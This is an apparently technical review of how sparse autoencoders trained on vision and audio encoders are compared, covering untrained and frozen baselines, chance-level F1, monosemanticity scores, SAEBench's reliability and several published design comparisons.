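The codes from an untrained SAE retain some information from the pretrained encoder. Two similar photographs have similar activations, and random weights turn similar activations into similar codes. This makes an untrained SAE a harder baseline to beat than random activations.

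The last baseline, an SAE trained on a randomly initialised network, tests the pretrained network more than the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues used it in SAEBench, where SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-1B generally scored much higher than SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy, except on targeted probe perturbation.

The usual upper baseline is a supervised probe on the activations. Klotz and colleagues trained one for each attribute and scored its yes-or-no predictions the same way as the latents. On CUB, every SAE design scored well below the probes. They infer that individual latents recover only part of the attribute information in the activations. Some of the gap may come from the matching method, though, because FBMP, unlike a probe, can't combine a stripes latent with a belly latent.

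A ceiling is especially useful for comparing pretrained encoders. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) trained probes to sort photographs into 100 classes. Probes on the original activations, which set the ceilings, were right 93.1% of the time for DINOv3 and 89.8% for CLIP. Probes on the latents of one SAE for each encoder scored 90.3% for DINOv3 and 88.2% for CLIP. The DINOv3 SAE scored higher but lost more accuracy relative to its ceiling, 2.8 points compared with 1.6 for the CLIP SAE. The ceilings may be a little low, because the probes had one fixed regularisation setting and stopped after 25 iterations.

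The baseline is the activations' own coordinates, often called raw neurons, or their PCA directions. These go through the same matching or probing procedure as the latents. For matching, each coordinate needs a threshold that makes it fire about as often as a latent does, because coordinates are almost never exactly zero. Each should also supply two candidates, one for high values and one for low values, because very low values can be meaningful too.

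Raw neurons are a weak baseline, as the SAEBench probing results showed. PCA is a better one because its directions depend on the data. If an SAE beats its untrained version but not PCA, it has learned something, but PCA does at least as well with less computation. Klotz and colleagues report a floor and a ceiling but no comparison with an alternative method such as PCA.

### Chance F1 is not zero

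A latent that has nothing to do with an attribute still gets some F1. Let $p$ be the attribute's prevalence, the share of images that have it, and let $q$ be the share of images on which the latent fires. If the two are unrelated, the latent's precision is $p$ and its recall is $q$, so on average

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2pq}{p + q}.$$

This rises with $q$. The best strategy for a latent without any information is therefore to fire on every image, which gives

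$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}.$$

A latent that is always on gets an F1 of 0.02 for a concept with a prevalence of 1%, 0.18 at 10% and 0.67 at 50%. If half the clips in a test set contain laughter, an F1 of 0.67 for "laughter" is therefore no evidence that a latent detects laughter. At CUB's average prevalence of about 10%, a single always-on latent matched to all 312 attributes could get an average F1 of up to 0.19.

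It helps to report precision next to F1. An always-on latent has a precision equal to the prevalence, which gives it away immediately.

### Why larger dictionaries raise the floor

As when selecting latents for a probe, a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches an attribute by chance. For example, if 10 of 100 photographs have an attribute and each latent fires on 10 photographs at random, the average latent fires on one photograph with the attribute, for an F1 of 0.10. Among 128 such latents, the best will most likely fire on four photographs with the attribute, for an F1 of 0.40. Among 4,096, the best will most likely fire on five, for an F1 of 0.50.

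Chance matters less with thousands of photographs, but the untrained baseline still rises with dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues scored an untrained TopK SAE at sizes from 128 to 4,096, and its matching score grew steadily with both CLIP and DINOv2, on both CUB and COCO. They attribute this to the larger pool of candidates. Chance is probably not the whole reason, because at a fixed $k$ the latents of a larger dictionary fire less often, which lowers their chance F1. A larger set of random directions is also more likely to include one that partly aligns with something the pretrained encoder represents.

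Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score at each dictionary size. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate why this subtraction matters and why it doesn't resolve every question.

| | 256 latents | 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Untrained SAE | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Trained minus untrained | 0.20 | 0.16 |
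| Share of the distance from floor to ceiling | 50% | 50% |

The larger dictionary has the higher raw score, the smaller one scores higher after we subtract each dictionary's baseline, and they tie if we divide each gain over its baseline by the range from that baseline to the ceiling.

Subtraction also overcorrects for strong matches. Suppose both dictionaries contain the same "giraffe" latent, with an F1 of 0.90, and the best latents in their untrained counterparts score 0.20 and 0.30, respectively. The adjusted scores are 0.70 and 0.60, even though neither match is due to chance. The correction makes more sense for weak matches, where the best latent may have matched by chance. It would also help to count the attributes whose score exceeds that of nearly all untrained SAEs in repeated trials.

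The floor also depends on how often the latents fire, so the untrained SAE should have the same L0 as the trained one. Klotz and colleagues show untrained scores only for a TopK SAE. If they subtracted these from the scores of a JumpReLU SAE, whose L0 depends on a penalty, the correction could be too large or too small.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a harder baseline. They trained SAEs on language models but kept some of the weights at or near their random starting values:

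- **Frozen Decoder:** the dictionary directions stay random, and the encoding layer learns to make use of them.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above, which is an angle of at most 37°.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoding weights stay random, and the SAE learns only its thresholds and its decoder.

The table gives their results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The probes had to detect concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text, and guessing would be right half the time.

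| | Explained variance | Probe on the best latent | Probe on five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, which seems too strong. Their summary gives the baselines 0.79 for explained variance and 0.69 for probing, against 0.85 and 0.72 for the trained SAEs. No single baseline reaches both scores, since the 0.79 comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder and the 0.69 from the Frozen Decoder. Across two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 21 of 30 comparisons of best-latent probing. With only three seeds, the other nine are weak evidence that the baselines match it. At layer 19 of the same model,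 the best frozen BatchTopK baseline scored 0.76 on best-latent probing and the trained SAE 0.81.

In best-latent probing, the Frozen Decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over the chance level of 0.50. A score of 0.70 therefore can't show that an SAE has found meaningful directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

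The baselines are also only partly random. The Frozen Decoder has a fully trained encoding layer, and in the table its random directions follow the covariance of real activations. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can partly align its directions with real features. A direction at the 0.8 limit has the form $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to it. If $u$ is a real feature of the model, the latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has almost no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, explained variance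 fell to 0.69 and best-latent probing to 0.64.

Which part is frozen matters for matching scores, because a latent's on/off pattern comes entirely from the encoding layer. An SAE with random directions could therefore in principle match attributes very well. The Frozen Encoder is closer to the untrained SAE that Klotz and colleagues used, since random weights determine what each of its latents responds to. It also did worst on an interpretability test in which one language model describes a latent and another predicts from that description where the latent fires. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

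#### High reconstruction without the right features

The same paper tests explained variance on artificial activations, where the true features are known. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. The SAEs had the ideal settings for this data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

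When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Sparse autoencoders may therefore miss rare attributes such as purple underparts. However, TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one, so the experiment is a poor basis for choosing a design.

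#### A small check on CLIP

Korznikov and colleagues checked images only briefly and qualitatively. They took existing SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a CLIP model and made copies with random weights. They picked latents from each SAE that fire on fewer than 0.1% of images, and looked at ImageNet photographs that activate those latents strongly, moderately and weakly. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed a clearer concept than the random ones. Many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs was not always sharp.

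This check had no scores and no raters blind to which SAE the images came from. It is a reason to run frozen baselines on vision encoders, but the numerical results apply only to language models.

### Scores that fail the sanity test

If a score is supposed to measure interpretability, it should at least fall when the SAE is untrained. Klotz and colleagues tested their matching score and three existing ones in this way:

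- **MS**, the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, takes the images that activate a latent, embeds them with a separate pretrained network and averages the similarity of each pair. Images that activate the latent strongly count for more.
- **FMS**, the feature monosemanticity score, trains a classifier to predict labelled concepts from the latents and measures how its performance changes when latents are added or removed.
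- **CKNNA**, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, measures whether inputs that are close neighbours in the original activations are still close neighbours in the code.

Trained SAEs were compared with an untrained TopK SAE and random activations, using CLIP on CUB and COCO. The matching score dropped clearly without training, for single latents and for groups. MS hardly changed on either dataset. FMS hardly changed on CUB but separated the conditions on COCO. CKNNA fell for random activations but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

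The CKNNA result is not very surprising, since random projections tend to preserve distances. A code can keep every photograph next to its neighbours even if none of its latents is interpretable. MS and FMS were designed to judge individual latents, which partly excuses their poor results, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge. An average over the whole dictionary may hide a minority of very good latents.

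A metric can separate trained SAEs from frozen ones without showing that the features are correct. Explained variance separated the two in every comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, but their artificial data show that it can be high even when the features are wrong.

#### MS depends on the network that measures similarity

Part of the problem with MS is that its chance level isn't zero. A latent that fires on random images has an expected MS equal to the average similarity between pairs of images, which depends on the network that embeds them. In July 2026, Filus and Pokuciński reported an average of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model of images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3. The MS of their TopK SAEs followed the same order, with CLIP always highest and DINOv3 lowest.

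When similarity is measured between embeddings, a monosemanticity score (MS) of 0.5 could be close to chance with CLIP but impressive with DINOv3. A fair comparison uses the same network to measure similarity for every SAE and reports the average similarity of random pairs.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a replacement that needs no outside network. Their Tversky monosemanticity score (TMS) compares the codes of pairs of images that activate the same latent. If one image activates latents for bird, branch and water, and the other for bird, branch and sky, they share two of the four latents, so their similarity is 0.5. TMS averages this similarity over many pairs. Across SAE configurations, its correlation with MS ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP.

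TMS has yet to pass the sanity test, since Filus and Pokuciński did not compare trained SAEs with untrained ones. They did track TMS during training, and it fell for the BLIP2 SAEs. They interpret such changes as phases in the development of the latents, but a score that falls as an SAE learns may not measure quality. Both MS and TMS also favour narrow concepts. A perfect "striped" latent would get a low score because it would fire on zebras, shirts and birds, which have little else in common.

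### What equal terms require

Baselines show whether a score is meaningful. A difference in scores between two SAEs can be attributed to their designs only if everything else is equal.

Both SAEs should be trained on activations from the same layer, with the same kind of vector, preprocessing and number of examples. Otherwise, differences between the SAEs may come from the data rather than their designs.

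Many scores depend strongly on sparsity (L0). Klotz and colleagues varied $k$ for a TopK SAE with 1,024 latents on CLIP's activations of CUB. The matching score was best at $k$ = 16 and 32 and fell sharply above that. A design with an L0 of 100 could therefore lose to one with an L0 of 32 because of sparsity alone. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training every design at several L0 levels between 20 and 200 and comparing the resulting curves. The curves should use the measured L0.

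The number of live latents in an SAE's dictionary matters as well as the total. If half of the latents are dead, fewer are available to match a concept, whether by chance or because they represent it.

**Tuning effort.** In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than other designs. When Karvonen and colleagues later trained them with a better method, ReLU SAEs had the most. The researchers believe that a large number of dead latents caused the original result. A similar reversal is possible whenever researchers tune their own design carefully and run older ones with default settings.

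Results differ between training runs with different seeds, and scoring the same SAE twice can also give different results if the test involves random sampling. Measuring both kinds of noise requires training several SAEs and scoring each one several times.

### SAEBench and its audit

SAEBench is the largest such comparison, with more than 200 SAEs of seven designs trained on two language models. Its main result is that Matryoshka SAEs with prefix nesting did best on five of eight measures, with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 between 40 and 200. However, they reconstructed less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and their advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200. The advantage was also smaller or absent in smaller dictionaries, which is relevant to vision studies that use a few thousand latents or fewer. Most of the other designs were hard to tell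 apart.

The five measures were feature absorption, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact in a language model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

In a May 2026 audit of most of SAEBench's measures, Chanin advises against using two of these five scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Matryoshka's three remaining wins include absorption, which its loss is meant to reduce and which the audit did not cover, and sparse probing, where Karvonen and colleagues call it best in their paper but "near best" in their online summary. The case for Matryoshka on language models is therefore still reasonable, but narrower than five wins out of eight suggests.

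In the audit, Chanin also ran each test five times on one SAE to measure how much its score varied, then calculated the smallest difference in score between two single runs that could be considered reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best-latent probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Best-latent probing, SAEBench's original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
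| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the original probing tasks and found a difference of 0.029 between their trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder. That would be within the noise if they had compared two single runs. They averaged over three seeds, which makes smaller differences detectable, but the difference was still not significant in their own test.

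Low noise in the test is not enough, because SAEs also vary between training runs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested levels, with three seeds each. The differences between versions stood out from random variation on only seven of 34 measures. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and probing with one and with five latents on the 113 datasets, where the differences were small. On several of the remaining measures, including best-latent probing on the original datasets, a different version scored best for each of the three seeds.

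Chanin rates the 113-dataset version of probing as the most reliable of the measures tested. It separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs well but could barely separate variants of one design. The measures also agreed with each other much less when the SAEs were similar. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 across the two designs and 0.08 among the Matryoshka variants.

All of this concerns language models, and the noise in CUB's matching scores may be larger or smaller. But a vision study that trains each design once and reports a difference of 0.01 still needs some evidence that a second run would rank the designs in the same order.

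### A checklist for reading a comparison table

1. **Look for an untrained SAE.** If there isn't one, calculate $2p/(1+p)$ from the attribute's prevalence and treat F1 scores near that value as chance.
2. **Check that the floor fits.** It should have the same dictionary size, L0 and matching procedure as the SAE it is compared with, including the number of latents allowed per attribute.
3. **Find the probe on the original activations.** Without it, a low score could be the fault of the pretrained encoder. See whether the researchers tuned it.
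4. **Ask what raw neurons or PCA would score.** If the table omits them, it can't show that an SAE was necessary.
5. **Compare the inputs.** Rows with different layers, pooling or training data do not compare designs.
6. **Read the measured L0 of every row.** Be suspicious if one design has a single, much higher value, and prefer curves over several levels.
7. **Count the live latents**, not just the dictionary size.
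8. **Compare the tuning.** A new design with 20 settings tried against an old one with default settings has an unfair advantage.
9. **Compare the gap with the spread between seeds.** If there was only one training run per design, small gaps don't establish a ranking.
10. **Find out what the score responds to.** It should fall for an untrained SAE and should not get worse as training proceeds. For MS, check which network measured similarity.
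11. **Check which labels chose the latents.** Choosing and scoring on the same examples inflates the result.

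## What comparisons on vision encoders have found

In five studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained several SAE designs on at least one vision encoder and compared them. No design appears in all five, and the measures also differ.

| Study | Vision encoders | Designs | What they scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2 | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Matching with labelled attributes |
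| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2, CLIP, ResNet | ReLU, TopK, gated | Classification, fit with a category tree |
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP, SigLIP | BatchTopK, Matryoshka | Monosemanticity |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP | ReLU, TopK, Matryoshka | Reconstruction, named concepts |
| Wang and colleagues | CLIP (and the language model GPT-2) | Sparsemax, ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU | Classification, reconstruction |

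Klotz and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach and colleagues) both use Matryoshka SAEs that combine prefix nesting with a batch-level sparsity budget. The difference between Matryoshka and BatchTopK in these two studies is therefore mainly the effect of nesting. Zaigrajew and colleagues use k-nesting, so their results are about a different design.

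### Matching with labelled attributes

Klotz and colleagues calculate matching scores by averaging F1 scores for groups of up to three latents and subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. All designs used $k = 32$ except JumpReLU, which had the same sparsity penalty at every dictionary size from 128 to 4,096. On CUB, the designs did best at very different dictionary sizes.

| Design | Best size on CLIP | Best size on DINOv2 |
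|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 256 | 256 |
| BatchTopK | 512 | 512 |
| TopK | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096, still rising | 4,096, still rising |

On CLIP, TopK scores higher than the other designs in large dictionaries, even though its score drops at 4,096 latents. Every design stays well below the supervised probe on CLIP. On DINOv2, JumpReLU with 4,096 latents has the highest score of all. A study with only one dictionary size could therefore give a misleading ranking.

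Matryoshka's score on DINOv2 falls sharply from 256 to 512 latents and then partly recovers, and JumpReLU's score on CLIP dips at 256 latents before it rises. These dips could easily come from variation between training runs. Klotz and colleagues describe no repeated runs with different seeds, so small differences between the designs may not be reliable.

On COCO, scores are higher, the designs differ less, and none declines early as BatchTopK and Matryoshka do on CUB. Klotz and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the labels, which name a small number of quite distinct objects. The exception is JumpReLU on DINOv2, which with 128 or 256 latents barely beat the untrained SAE. The sparsity penalty may have been wrong for those dictionaries and left far more or fewer than 32 latents active.

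The test of different values of $k$ used only TopK SAEs on CLIP. Matching on CUB was best at $k = 16$ and $k = 32$. On COCO, scores were about the same from $k = 8$ to $k = 32$ and fell at higher values.

Part of this pattern may come from how common the labels are. With $k = 8$, the average latent fires on 0.8% of photographs, so three average latents cover at most 2.3%. A typical CUB attribute is present in about 10% of photographs, so three latents would miss most of those photographs even with no false positives. With $k = 32$, three average latents can cover up to 9.4%. A COCO photograph shows only a few of the 80 labelled objects, so most labels are rarer and a small $k$ does less harm. The best $k$ for matching may therefore depend as much on the labels as on CLIP.

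The other designs had no such test. If BatchTopK or Matryoshka does best at a different $k$, comparing all the designs at $k = 32$ favours TopK.

### Classifying images from the latents

Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on the class tokens of ImageNet photographs. They then trained a linear classifier on the whole code to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested it on ordinary validation photographs and on four sets of images that differ from the training data. The table gives the accuracy in percent for the original activations and for an SAE with an expansion factor of 8.

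| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 + SAE | CLIP | CLIP + SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation set | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R) | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve generalisation to unfamiliar images, but the table supports this only for some kinds of image. Averaged over the four shifted sets, the SAE lowers accuracy from 67.6% to 66.7% for DINOv2 and from 55.8% to 55.4% for CLIP. DINOv2 loses more accuracy on paintings and cartoons than it gains on the other three sets combined, and it isn't obvious why accuracy falls on these images but not on pencil sketches. For ResNet, an older image classifier trained only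 on ImageNet, the SAE lowers accuracy on all five sets.

Where accuracy improves, sparsity seems to be part of the reason. SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original activations, so the gains can't come only from giving the classifier more inputs. But Olson and colleagues lacked the computing resources to tune the classifiers, and they suspect that tuning would raise the baseline.

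Comparisons on vision encoders have found little difference between ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs in classification, although TopK reconstructed unfamiliar images well. This is weak evidence that the three designs are equally good at isolating concepts, because the classifier uses all the features together and can do well even if no single feature isolates a concept.

Sparsity had a clearer effect, but it depended on the encoder. Accuracy fell at high sparsity for CLIP and stayed fairly steady for DINOv2. When Olson and colleagues trained the classifier on the pre-activations instead of the code, SAEs with strong penalties reached high accuracy again, so the activation function had removed class information that the encoding weights had kept.

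The classification test for sparsemax is harder because it uses only a few latents for each class. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on CLIP's class and patch tokens. They tested zero-shot classification on 11 datasets, including pets, aircraft, textures and satellite images, and averaged the results over three seeds. As the results on food photographs showed, a small change in $k$ can considerably raise or lower TopK's accuracy in this test, so an advantage for sparsemax at a single $k$ could come from a poor choice of $k$. Wang and colleagues also judge sparsemax latents clearer than BatchTopK latents, based on example images.

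### Latents that follow a category tree

A latent might represent "whale" rather than one species of whale. To look for such latents, Olson and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges the ImageNet classes in a tree. For each latent, they listed the classes it fires on and found the smallest branch containing them all. The latent's coverage is the share of that branch's classes it fires on.

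Suppose the whale branch contains two ImageNet classes, killer whale and grey whale. A latent that fires on both has a coverage of 1. If it also fires on submarines, the smallest common branch contains most of ImageNet, and the coverage drops below 1%. The measure therefore penalizes a single unrelated class heavily, but it is too lenient on latents that fire on only one class, which automatically have a coverage of 1.

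Across the 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE latents had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original coordinates. In layer 36, 90 latents exactly covered a group of several classes, such as woodwind instruments or warships. Training clearly finds some higher-level groups, but only about one latent in a thousand had coverage above 0.99. The results do not compare SAE designs, because the layer-by-layer SAEs all appear to be ReLU SAEs.

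Pach and colleagues used a different tree to check whether prefix nesting puts general concepts first. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP activations for iNaturalist's photographs of living things. Its prefixes had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activate it most and measured the depth in the tree of each species pair's closest common ancestor, with greater depth meaning a more specific latent.

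The average depth rose from 2.92 for the second group of latents to 4.06 for the last, as expected from the argument for nesting. But the first group, of three latents, averaged 3.33, so it was more specific than the second. An ordinary SAE with latents sorted by how often they fire would have been a useful control, since latents that fire often are likely to be more general even without nesting.

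### Monosemanticity

Pach and colleagues compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs by MS, the average similarity of the images that activate a latent. They trained both on five layers of CLIP with $k = 20$ and expansion factors from 1 to 64. The table shows the results for the last layer, with BatchTopK first in each cell and Matryoshka second. The two average columns differ only in the network used to measure image similarity.

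| Expansion factor | MS of the best latent (DINOv2) | Average MS (DINOv2) | Average MS (CLIP) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 70.1% / 66.8% |
| 4 | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 77.1% / 74.1% |
| 16 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 78.6% / 77.6% |
| 64 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 79.1% / 78.2% |

Pach and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka is better overall, and the scores of the best latents support this. Over all layers and expansion factors, Matryoshka's best latent scores higher in 24 of 30 settings, ties in five and scores lower in one. However, a dictionary has 768 to 65,536 latents, depending on the setting, so the best latent's score is little evidence about the rest. A score of 1.00 means that the activating images are practically identical, and a latent could reach this by firing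 on a few near-duplicates.

The averages favour Matryoshka less. With DINOv2 as the judge, it leads for most expansion factors, but by no more than 0.05, and the lead mostly disappears at an expansion factor of 64. With CLIP as the judge, BatchTopK has the higher average in all five layers at that expansion factor.

Both designs scored far above CLIP's original coordinates, which averaged about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the judge. This held even at an expansion factor of 1, so the improvement doesn't depend on having more latents than coordinates.

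### Named concepts and reconstruction

Zaigrajew and colleagues counted how many latents they could name automatically. CLIP places words and images in the same space, so they compared each latent's decoder direction with CLIP's embeddings of common words. They named a latent only if its cosine similarity with one word was above 0.42 and at least twice its similarity with the next closest word. The SAEs in the table have 6,144 latents, and the two k-nested SAEs differ in how much weight the loss gives to the sparse reconstructions.

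| SAE | Share of latents at zero | Unexplained variance | Latents dead in training | Named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 0.950 | 0.172 | 335 | 238 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 0.900 | 0.011 | 296 | 134 |
| k-nested, more weight on sparse terms | 0.829 | 0.007 | 4 | 140 |
| k-nested, equal weights | 0.748 | 0.002 | 22 | 125 |
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.003$ | 0.649 | 0.004 | 0 | 29 |
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.553 | 0.002 | 0 | 8 |

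TopK found more named concepts than the nested design, although the paper's abstract highlights the more than 120 found with the nested design. With $k$ between 32 and 128, TopK yielded 197 to 238 named concepts across the three dictionary sizes tested, and the nested SAEs yielded 98 to 140. The count mostly falls as the codes become less sparse, so it may reflect sparsity more than design.

Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that a TopK SAE with a small $k$ mixes several concepts in its strongest latents. They looked at images with a latent value above 15. Named latents accounted for none of the 18 such cases for TopK with $k = 64$, 8 of 12 for TopK with $k = 256$, and 8 of 21 for the nested SAE with more weight on sparse terms. These counts are very small.

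The naming test also rejects some good latents. For example, the vocabulary contains both "blue" and "bleu", so a latent for blue may fail because the next best word is nearly as similar. The test also uses only decoder directions, so it doesn't show whether a latent fires on the right images.

Zaigrajew and colleagues claim that the nested design gives a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The claim is convincing against ReLU, since the equally weighted nested SAE reaches the same unexplained variance as the weaker-penalty ReLU SAE while keeping many more latents at zero. The comparison with TopK is less clear because the table has no pair with equal sparsity. The sparser nested SAE leaves less variance unexplained than TopK with $k = 256$, but it uses about 1,050 latents per image. TopK was also at a disadvantage in training, since Zaigrajew and colleagues used no method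 for reviving dead latents and TopK needed one most.

No method consistently reconstructs best in other comparisons either. Zhang and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK tied on DINOv3, while matching pursuit did best in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. On CLIP's last layer, BatchTopK reconstructed better than Matryoshka at every expansion factor that Pach and colleagues tried.

### Missing comparisons

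Klotz and colleagues ran the only one of the five studies that matches latents with labelled attributes. Its results can be used to directly compare any two of TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and prefix-nested Matryoshka SAEs. None of the five studies compares the original ReLU design, gated SAEs, sparsemax or k-nesting with any other design on such labels.

Only the study by Wang and colleagues includes both gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and it reports their reconstruction errors on GPT-2. With 3,072 latents, the normalised error on web text was 0.078 for the gated SAE and 0.051 for JumpReLU. With 24,576 latents, the gated SAE's error rose to 0.489, while JumpReLU's stayed at 0.051. A larger dictionary should not reconstruct so much worse, so the gated SAEs probably had unsuitable training settings.

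The attribute-matching scores that Klotz and colleagues report for JumpReLU SAEs can't replace a test of gated SAEs. With tied weights, both designs apply a threshold to each latent, but they learn these thresholds from different losses, so they may not match attributes equally well.

### Why the order changes

The studies agree more about sparsity than about which design is better. In Pach and colleagues' experiments with a Matryoshka SAE, raising $k$ from 1 to 50 lowered the average MS from 0.37 to 0.07, a much larger change than any difference between their two designs. (They give the expansion factor as 16, but the results for $k = 20$ are identical to those of their SAE with an expansion factor of 1.) Counts of named concepts also favour sparse codes, and the matching scores fall when $k$ rises above 32. A very small $k$ would still be a poor choice for recovering attributes. With $k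 = 1$, the Matryoshka SAE explained only 31.3% of the variance and could represent only one of a bird's attributes at a time.

The effect of dictionary size depends on the dataset. On CUB, larger dictionaries lower the matching scores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and these two designs also get worse at reconstructing new CUB photographs as size increases. Memorisation of the training photographs or a badly fitting test-time threshold could explain both results. Neither problem appears on COCO, which has about twenty times as many training photographs. The ranking of the designs for large dictionaries on CUB may therefore partly reflect how well they cope with limited data.

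The best dictionary sizes for CUB are also the same for CLIP and DINOv2, even though CLIP's activations are much wider. This is further evidence that the data matter more here than the expansion factor.

Changing the pretrained encoder can help one sparse autoencoder design and hurt another. In Klotz and colleagues' results for CUB, TopK and JumpReLU score slightly higher with DINOv2 than with CLIP, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka score lower. Their CLIP model is also much larger than their DINOv2 model, so the difference may come from model size rather than training method.

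Pach and colleagues' results show a similar effect. When CLIP is used to compute MS, Matryoshka has a higher average MS than BatchTopK in 15 of 30 settings for SAEs trained on CLIP, but in only 1 of 24 for SAEs trained on SigLIP, a related model of images and text. Most of these differences are 0.01 or 0.02.

The same SAEs can rank differently under different **measures**, because each measure misses different errors. Suppose that, among 100 birds with striped breasts, one latent fires on only the five with the clearest stripes, while another fires on 80 of them and on 20 plain birds. The first could have a higher MS because its five images look alike, but its F1 for the attribute "striped breast" is only 0.10, compared with 0.80 for the second. A design that learns many latents like the first could therefore do well by MS but badly when matched to labelled attributes.

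## What comparisons on audio encoders have found

Most of the audio studies described here trained a single SAE design and measured how many of its latents are needed to recognise or erase an attribute. Klotz and colleagues compared several designs on labelled attributes for CLIP and DINOv2, but none of these audio studies did so. The audio results are therefore more informative about the pretrained encoders and the attributes than about the SAE designs.

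Aparin and colleagues tried TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Whisper and HuBERT. They chose BatchTopK, without using labels, because it did slightly better on reconstruction and sparsity, and they used it from then on. Guinot and colleagues tried three designs on music but don't give separate scores for them. No audio result confirms or contradicts, for example, TopK's lead in large dictionaries on CUB.

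### Speaker traits in Whisper and HuBERT

Aparin and colleagues trained classifiers for four tasks: distinguishing male from female speakers, clean from noisy speech, five English accents, and five emotions. They ranked the 6,144 latents by Fisher score and ran two tests. In the first, they kept only the top $k$ latents, decoded them and trained a logistic regression on the result. In the second, they removed the top $k$ and trained on the rest.

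Capturing most of the information took 10 to 150 latents for the two-way tasks and 500 to 3,000 for accent and emotion. Erasing it took more, about 2,000, which Aparin and colleagues attribute to redundancy and to the many cues that make up a trait such as accent.

Three thousand latents is hard to call compact, since a probe on the whole activation in these models uses only 768 coordinates. By this count, the SAE can make accent or emotion less compact than it was in the original activation. A probe might need fewer latents if the ranking accounted for overlap between them.

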